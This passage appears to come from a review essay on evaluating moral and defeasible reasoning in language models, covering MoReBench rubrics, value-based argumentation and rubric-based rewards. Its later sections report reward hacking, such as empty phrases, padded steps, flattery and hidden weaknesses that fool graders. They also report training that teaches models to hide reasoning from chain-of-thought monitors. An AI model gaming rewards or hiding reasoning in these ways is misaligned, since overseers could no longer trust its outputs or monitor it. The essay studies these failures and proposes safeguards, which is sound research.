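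To check that the rubrics were fair to both sides, Chiu and colleagues had two groups of experts write strong essays for opposite conclusions on 30 dilemmas. The two groups' average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, from which the researchers infer that the rubrics do not favor either conclusion. But the averages would be close even if every rubric strongly favored one conclusion. The first group argued for a randomly assigned conclusion on each dilemma and the second group for the other one, so the favored essays would be split about evenly between the groups. The size of the gap between the two essays' scores on each dilemma would be more informative.

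All these results concern how people and models apply an existing rubric. The experts who checked whether an answer identified Alex as the strongest climber did not have to decide whether a good answer must do so, or why doing so is worth two points. The second expert's review helps, but, as with *PRBench*, it doesn't show that two experts working independently would have chosen the same criteria.

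### Models as rubric writers

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) say they think *MoReBench* underestimates models, because an answer to a dilemma need not mention every consideration its author knows about. They therefore gave models the experts' task of writing a rubric independently, with each model taking the place of a second expert. An AI judge then decided whether the model's rubric included the point underlying each human criterion.

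| Model | Human content covered by its rubric | Score of its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The models can clearly identify considerations that their answers leave out. But Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered more of the content in the human rubrics than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main considerations in these dilemmas may be easy to list, or the judge may have accepted loose matches. A cruder test based on text similarity found close matches for only 53.5% of the distinct human points, though such tests can miss paraphrases. Comparing each human rubric with a model's rubric for a different dilemma would show how many matches come from points that fit almost any case.

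The experts and the models also each raised points that the other left out. On 100 dilemmas chosen to favor the humans, Zhu and Lazar counted 2.26 times as many model-only points as human-only points, partly because GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per dilemma and the experts about 23. Consequences made up 36% of the human-only points but 15% of the model-only ones, while 45% of the model-only points were about practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion.

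One dilemma concerns a music journalist asked to write about a band whose singer faces misconduct allegations. Only the human rubric included the question of whether blameless band members should suffer for the singer's conduct, and only GPT-5.4's included whether the journalist's love of the band was a source of bias. Both points are relevant, but a good answer could omit either.

*MoReBench* had told its experts to avoid this problem by choosing criteria that most good answers would meet, whatever their line of argument. GPT-5.4, the strictest of three AI judges, judged that 44% of the human criteria broke this rule. It rewrote them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3. The three judges unanimously rejected 23.8% of a sample of human criteria, compared with 5.8% of model-written ones.

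The rewriting made criteria easier and more general. One original criterion required the answer to point out that calming techniques would help more if the user was having a panic attack and had not taken contaminated drugs. The new version requires it to recognize uncertainty about the cause and weigh the limited role of calming techniques against a possible emergency. The original included a specific fact that would change the advice, which is what a grader of defeasible steps should look for.

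Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models can organize moral considerations well. After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. These scores could also mean that the rubrics no longer distinguish strong reasoning from weak. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that the rubrics don't properly test whether a recommendation fits the reasoning behind it.

They also write that, without a human comparison, nobody can tell whether a score of 60% is good. The experts' essays in *MoReBench* allow a rough comparison. Strong essays of about 500 words scored 0.53 to 0.55, which is about the same as Llama 3.2 3B's 54.4% if both papers used the same scale. Such a small model is unlikely to reason as well as a trained philosopher, so the rubrics probably reward mainly coverage, and a longer answer has more chances to mention each point.

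### Using moral rubrics as rewards

Specific criteria penalize good answers that take a different line of argument, but general criteria may be so easy to meet that a model learns nothing from them. Five models scored between 94% and 97% on the rewritten criteria, and a criterion that every attempt meets contributes nothing under GRPO. A compromise would be to keep the specific criteria but give full credit for meeting, say, any four out of ten.

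*Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models with the original *MoReBench* rubrics as the reward. Its small judge model agreed with GPT-5 87% of the time on the main dilemmas. The best training method raised one model's score from 0.37 to 0.67, so a model can learn to satisfy such rubrics.

Their reward is the share of positive points an answer earns minus the share of negative points it incurs. This formula penalizes rare flaws heavily. The full Himalayan rubric has 45 positive points and 6 negative ones. Claiming that one option is universally correct incurs half the negative points, which lowers the reward by 0.50, more than missing seven critically important criteria would. Under *MoReBench*'s own formula, the same claim lowers the score by 3/51, or about 0.06. A model trained with the first formula would have a much stronger incentive to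 avoid firm conclusions, even with the same expert weights.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues expected good moral answers to vary more than good mathematical ones, but in all six comparisons they show, high-scoring moral answers clustered more tightly. In one dilemma, a fashion blogger can gain career opportunities by praising a poor dress. Six answers from models trained with three different methods all listed the pros and cons of each option, then recommended writing an honest but constructive review and speaking privately with the brand.

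The researchers suggest that the clustering occurs because few responses to a dilemma are ethically appropriate. The rubrics may also have caused it, because criteria that most good answers should meet tend to reward one kind of answer, a balanced survey followed by a compromise.

A model that writes better moral justifications may not act more morally. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 models and found that some gave justifications that did not match the actions they chose.

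### Steps that depend on a ranking of values

A rubric can reward an answer for weighing two values, but it does not settle how to label a step that is sound only if one value outranks the other. Bench-Capon, in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, adds values to Dung's method of working out which arguments survive. Every argument promotes a value, such as life or property. An attack succeeds unless the argument under attack promotes a higher-ranked value:

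$$A \text{ defeats } B \iff A \text{ attacks } B \text{ and } \mathrm{val}(B) \not> \mathrm{val}(A)$$

Once someone has chosen a ranking, Dung's procedure runs as before, using only the attacks that succeed.

Bench-Capon's main example is about Hal, a diabetic who accidentally loses his insulin. He is close to a coma when he enters the house of Carla, who is also diabetic, and uses some of her insulin.

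| | Argument | Value | Attacked by | Life ranked first | Property ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hal may use another person's property to save his life. | Life | 2, 5 | rejected | rejected |
| 2 | Hal must compensate Carla by replacing the insulin. | Property | 3 | accepted | accepted |
| 3 | He may take it even if he is too poor to compensate her. | Life | 4, 6 | rejected | rejected |
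| 4 | Poverty is no defense to theft. | Property | 1 | accepted | accepted |
| 5 | Taking the insulin endangers Carla's life. | Life | 2 | accepted | rejected |
| 6 | Nobody may save their own life by endangering another's. | Life | 1 | accepted | accepted |

If life ranks first, argument 5 survives because its only attacker promotes property. Argument 5 defeats argument 1, since both promote life. Nothing then attacks 4 or 6, and 6 defeats 3, which leaves 2 without an attacker. If property ranks first, argument 2 survives and defeats both 1 and 5. Arguments 4 and 6 again have no attackers, and they defeat 3. Bench-Capon concludes that Hal may take the insulin only if he replaces it before Carla needs it, whichever value ranks first.

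The results suggest a three-way label for a step:

| Label | When the step stands | Arguments | How a grader could treat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Under every ranking | 2, 4, 6 | Count it as sound |
| Value-dependent | Under some rankings | 5 | Check that the answer states the ranking and keeps to it |
| Indefensible | Under no ranking | 1, 3 | Count it as unsound |

This lets a grader reject some steps outright without treating a disputed value judgment as a mistake. Like other labels for defeasible steps, these can change with the facts. If Carla is a pharmacist who doesn't need insulin herself, argument 5 no longer applies. Arguments 1 and 3 are then acceptable if life ranks first, and 2, 4 and 6 are acceptable if property does, so all five are now value-dependent. An answer that accepted both 1 and 4 would be inconsistent, so a grader would have to check the value-dependent steps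 together.

The method requires graders to agree on what each argument attacks and which value it promotes. A grader could assign argument 2 to the value of life, because replacing the insulin removes the danger to Carla. Argument 5 would then no longer stand under either ranking. In the study of the Clinton–Trump debate, trained annotators sometimes disagreed about whether an argument appealed to a value at all, so graders could realistically disagree here too.

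The number of rankings also grows quickly with the number of values. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (2011) works through all six rankings of three values, but five values have 120. *MoReBench* takes a simpler approach in 150 of its scenarios. It gives the model a moral theory to apply and grades it by that theory's standards. Models averaged 65.9% on Kantian ethics, which derives duties from principles that everyone could follow, and 56.7% on a theory that bases morality on bargains between self-interested people.

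### If there is a right answer anyway

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. They argue that disagreement about a dilemma doesn't show that it has no right answer, just as disagreement among doctors doesn't show that a patient has no correct diagnosis. Critics reply that test results often settle medical disputes, while moral disputes can continue after everyone agrees on the facts. A realist can answer that some truths are hard to discover.

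Snoswell and colleagues infer from reasonable disagreement that there is often no single correct answer, and the realist objection applies directly to that inference. If turning back is the right decision for the expedition, a brilliant essay for pushing on has reached a false conclusion, and a rubric that scores it the same as an equally well-reasoned essay for turning back doesn't reflect this. But graders can't reliably tell which conclusion is right, and that is enough reason to grade the reasoning, even without the disputed inference.

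Realism matters more to what the labels mean. A step is labelled "value-dependent" if it relies on a particular ranking of values, whether or not that ranking is correct. A realist who believes that life outranks property would call argument 5 sound. A robust step can also be false. Bench-Capon calls such arguments "objectively acceptable", meaning only that no ranking of the values defeats them. They could still rest on a false premise or be defeated by an objection that nobody has raised.

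The Himalayan rubric deducts three points for calling one option universally correct, which comes close to penalizing moral realism. If "universally" means in all circumstances, even a realist could accept the deduction. If it means that everyone in the leader's position ought to turn back, the deduction penalizes a respectable philosophical view. A fairer criterion would deduct points for ignoring the reasons on the other side, however confident the conclusion.

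### Judgment without a checklist

Particularists such as Dancy object to using a checklist at all. They think good moral judgment does not depend on applying principles, and that no list of criteria can settle in advance what will matter, because a reason's force varies with context. *MoReBench* partly meets this objection because its experts wrote a separate rubric for each dilemma. But each criterion's weight stays fixed whatever else an answer contains, so an answer earns two points for identifying Alex as the strongest climber even if it draws no conclusion from it. Rewriting criteria to fit most good answers makes them less sensitive to the case. A fixed ranking of values has a similar weakness, since someone might put life above property in Hal's case and still reject some expensive safety rules.

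Particularists also stress the skill of noticing what matters in a situation. Written dilemmas test this skill poorly because the writer has already picked out the relevant facts. Snoswell and colleagues found only one paper among the 69 in which models had to find the morally relevant details in a raw stream of information. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues make the same criticism in *Discerning What Matters* (2025) and propose assessing five separate skills, including weighing the relevant features and recognizing when information is missing. Particularists could accept much of this, because skills can be exercised differently in each case.

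A rubric can catch omissions even if no checklist captures good judgment. For example, an answer about the expedition that never considers the danger to Alex is bad on almost any view. The particularist alternative is to have experienced people judge each answer as a whole, but such judges often disagree. A developer could combine the two by using a short rubric to decide which answers pass, then having graders read those answers in full and compare them.

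## What happens when models are trained to please a step grader

A grader can be good at choosing among the answers a model already writes and still be a bad training target. Best-of-N selection picks the highest-scoring answer from a handful of the model's ordinary answers. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, samples from the changed model and repeats, so a rare mistake by the grader can eventually shape most of what the model writes.

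Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains an empty phrase that always gets full marks. The phrase turns up in fewer than 1% of batches of eight, so it hardly affects best-of-8 selection. But if each round of training doubles the odds of the phrase appearing, about half of all answers contain it after ten rounds and 97% after fifteen. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns the reward without doing the intended task.

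### What models learned to write

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a small model on competition mathematics using only scores from process reward models. With one grader, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never passed 4%. With another, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the model had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That grader scored a solution by its lowest-scoring step, so the model could avoid a low score by making no claims that could be wrong.

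The researchers then reworded the first model's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 before training, so about 43% of the gain came from wording. The rest did not necessarily come from better reasoning, since nearly all the answers were still wrong. An ordinary test would have given little warning of this, because rewording solutions that did not come from such training changed the scores from a larger version of the grader by only 0.02 on average. However, the problems were very hard for such a small model, so it had little chance of earning the reward by solving them correctly.

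Other tricks depend on how the reward combines the step scores. The table gives examples from Tiwari and colleagues, *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025), *Stop Summation* (2025) and *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026).

| What earned the reward | What the model learned to write | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A high score on the weakest step | One harmless sentence | Tiwari and colleagues |
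| A large share of correct steps | Simple operations split into many tiny steps | Rahman and colleagues |
| Correct steps, divided by the number of steps | The whole solution as a single step | Rahman and colleagues |
| A favorable verdict on the solution | An unrelated, already solved problem at the end | Rahman and colleagues |
| A high sum of step scores | "Thinking" steps that never solve the problem | *Stop Summation* |
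| Sentences that fit the source text | True sentences that add nothing | *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* |

Any model that numbers its own steps can use the second trick, which is to add safe steps that raise the average score without fixing the mistake.

Repetition is another common result. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), rewards from two conventional step graders climbed quickly as answers became repetitive and accuracy declined. In *Chart-RVR* (2025), models rewarded for longer reasoning produced blank lines and identical steps. A reward for length does not always lead to padding. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model that got a bonus for writing at least three lines of reasoning averaged about six, and its correct answers contained more lines and more arithmetic than its wrong ones.

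### Ticking rubric items

Models can exploit rubrics in similar ways. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions while an AI judge marked which criteria each answer met. At regular intervals, three stronger models checked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. On medical questions, the share of these marks that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% with a weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with a better one. Both judges mistakenly gave credit for meeting half of a criterion, for a point that the answer never stated, or for touching on the right topic without making the required claim.

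A model could also score well on the rubric yet get worse overall. After medical training with the better judge, the three stronger models rated the trained model's answers higher on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but rated the untrained model's answers higher on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by about 1.1 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, and only 9% rewarded being accurate or leaving something out. The *MoReBench* rubrics are similarly lopsided. All the judges were AI models, so doctors might have preferred different answers.

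Models can also raise their scores through tone. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and wordiness among the ways models exploit rubric judges. The legal model that nearly quadrupled its citations without applying statutes any better is a similar case.

### Why defeasible steps are more exposed

In the ticket problem, a grader can check the step by subtracting 10 from 60, however confidently the step is worded. To judge whether the vehicle ban covers an ambulance, a grader has to think of exceptions that the step may not mention. A persuasive step makes this less likely, because a grader who is already convinced has little reason to look for exceptions.

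Suppose a step holds only if an exception doesn't apply, and the model can't rule the exception out. If the step mentions this, the grader gives it 0.5. If the step leaves it out, the grader gives 0 when they notice the omission and 1 when they don't. With a grader who notices 40% of the time, leaving it out scores 0.6 on average, so training teaches the model to omit the weakness. Mentioning it scores higher on average only if the grader notices more than half of the omissions.

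Careful graders may not solve this, since even the experts who graded debate posts did not clearly separate logic from persuasion. Stronger AI judges do not fully solve it either. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, describes an experiment in which models exploited every judge that scored answers without reasoning first. Judges that reasoned first were harder to exploit, but models trained on their scores learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge the researchers used to check the results.

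The other difficulty is that informal reasoning has no answer key to reveal the failure. Tiwari and colleagues knew their training had gone wrong because they had one. Without it, a reward above 0.8 would have looked like success. Yang, Fu and colleagues warn in their survey that rewards become easier to exploit as they rest less on independent evidence.

This argument is mostly theoretical. The most complete collapses happened in mathematics, and none of these studies directly compared step rewards for the two kinds of reasoning.

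### The case for many narrow criteria

Someone could reply that step scores and rubrics are harder to fool than a single overall grade. One quality, such as fluency, can raise an overall grade, but an answer judged on ten criteria has to satisfy the grader on each of them. If an empty answer had an independent 50% chance of passing each criterion, it would pass all ten about once in 1,000 tries.

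*Checking the Checkers* cites a checklist judge that trained better models than specialized reward models did, although it was less accurate on a standard benchmark. Rahman and colleagues trained a grader to explain its judgment of every step before giving a final verdict. When they rewarded a mathematics model with that verdict, without an answer key, its average accuracy reached 47.4%, compared with 43.9% when the reward came from the key. They first had to add formatting rules to stop the model from appending solved problems.

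The calculation overstates the benefit of rubrics, though. The reward is usually the share of criteria met, so the empty answer still earns half the marks on average. The grader's mistakes are also not independent when one model judges all ten criteria. Narrow criteria probably help most when a grader can check each one against a source or a fixed rule, as in the training on risk of bias in medical trials. They offer less protection when the grader has to judge whether an answer weighs two values fairly, because that is another general impression.

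### Presented arguments and private reasoning

Current reasoning models usually write a long private chain of thought before the answer a user sees. A grader could score the answer's argument or the private reasoning behind it. Scoring the private reasoning carries an extra risk, because developers also read it to look for misbehavior. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explains that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than watching only what a model does and says. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from several rival laboratories, calls such monitoring a "fragile opportunity".

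In experiments at OpenAI, Baker and colleagues (2025) found that penalizing unwanted thoughts can teach a model to stop stating them without giving up the behavior. Davies and Bearman (2026) cite this as a continuing threat to oversight in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Several later studies also found that training against a monitor makes private reasoning less informative. A step grader for private reasoning could create similar pressure even if it were meant only to improve the arguments.

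Leaving private reasoning ungraded does not fully protect its usefulness for monitoring. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models with deliberately flawed rewards that scored only their outputs. In one task, the prompt set a word limit and the reward favored exceeding it. The models learned to do what the reward favored, while their private reasoning mostly kept discussing the task as stated. An AI monitor reading that reasoning flagged only 18% of the violations on average. A flawed rubric for finished arguments might have the same effect.

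The damage may be partly reversible. Yan and Hewitt made private reasoning more informative by describing in the training prompts what the reward favored. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports gains from training directly for informative reasoning, but it is not yet clear how well those gains last through further training.

OpenAI aims not to grade private reasoning during reinforcement learning, but found that it had accidentally done so with some models. It concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, judges in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (CoT is short for chain of thought) that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. Redwood also criticizes Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against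 the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, though it notes that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on reading private reasoning.

Monitoring is becoming harder for other reasons too. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's private reasoning was substantially less useful for monitoring than that of earlier models, and that the model could do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have reported similar difficulties with their newest models.

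In law, policy and ethics, it is safer to have the model set out its argument in the answer and score only that. But the model may have reached its conclusion in a different way, so training could improve its advocacy more than its thinking. *MoReBench* scored the reasoning that models wrote before answering, which is reasonable for a test, but using such scores as a training reward would be risky.

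### Safeguards

**Crediting steps only when the outcome is right** has some of the best evidence, but it requires a keyed answer. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, the researchers' own method tied step rewards closely to the final result, and it avoided the repetition and falling accuracy that the other step graders caused. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SophiaVL-R1*, use a gentler version for questions about images. They compare the average reasoning score $\mu_c$ of attempts with right answers and the average $\mu_w$ of attempts with wrong ones. If the wrong attempts score higher, they multiply the reasoning reward by

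$$\gamma = e^{\mu_c - \mu_w}$$

With averages of 0.5 and 0.8, the reward keeps 74% of its weight, so a misleading score has less effect but still counts. The full method, which also phases out the reasoning reward over time, scored 71.3% on a visual mathematics test, against 69.9% for training on outcomes alone. Most ethical and policy questions have no substitute for the answer key. In some legal cases a court's decision could serve as one, but using it would penalize sound arguments for the losing side.

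Refreshing the grader doesn't require an answer key. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on a fixed medical rubric. On a separate medical test, the score given by the judge used in training rose to 72%, while the score given by a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% and then fell. They then trained new models, hiding a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. The judge graded every attempt at a question on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable.

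| Stronger judge's score | Fixed rubric | Half the criteria hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, best during training | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Medical, late in training | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Science, best during training | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Science, late in training | 50.4 | 57.4 |

Varying the criteria mainly slowed the decline. Stopping at the peak would have achieved almost as much, but finding the peak usually requires a better judge. As a substitute, Mahmoud and colleagues have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less probable those answers become without it. Once that gap stops shrinking, the model has probably learned what it can from the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this signal peaked within 100 training steps of the stronger judges' scores. The signal only shows when a model has stopped improving on the rubric, so it would not reveal a rubric that rewards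 the wrong things. Writing new criteria as the model changes might fix that, but neither study tested it.

**Having a second model raise objections before the grader scores a step** also works without a key, in principle. It addresses the grader's main weakness with defeasible steps, which is failing to think of a defeater. None of these studies used it in training. The nearest evidence is from Rahman and colleagues, who had a model criticize its own check of a mathematical solution and then revise the check. They tried this among several ways of using more computation for checking, and all of them made the resulting graders better at finding errors, by 1.9 to 5.9 points out of 100. In law or ethics, the grader would still have to decide which objections succeed, and a model could learn to write replies that merely sound convincing. Models from 2025 were also poor at recognizing useful critical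 questions, so many of the objections might be irrelevant.

**Auditing with human experts who did not write the rubric** needs no answer key either. People who write a rubric are likely to look for the points they listed, while outsiders can notice what the list omits. The evidence so far comes from AI auditors. In the medical study, judges working without the rubric found a decline that the rubric scores did not show, and *Checking the Checkers* mentions an auditing model that flagged all six training runs with reward hacking.

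A fairly small human audit could detect large damage. If experts preferred the untrained model's answers 78% of the time, as the AI judges did, an audit of 30 pairs of answers would detect that preference about nine times out of ten. Detecting a 55% preference would take roughly 800 pairs.
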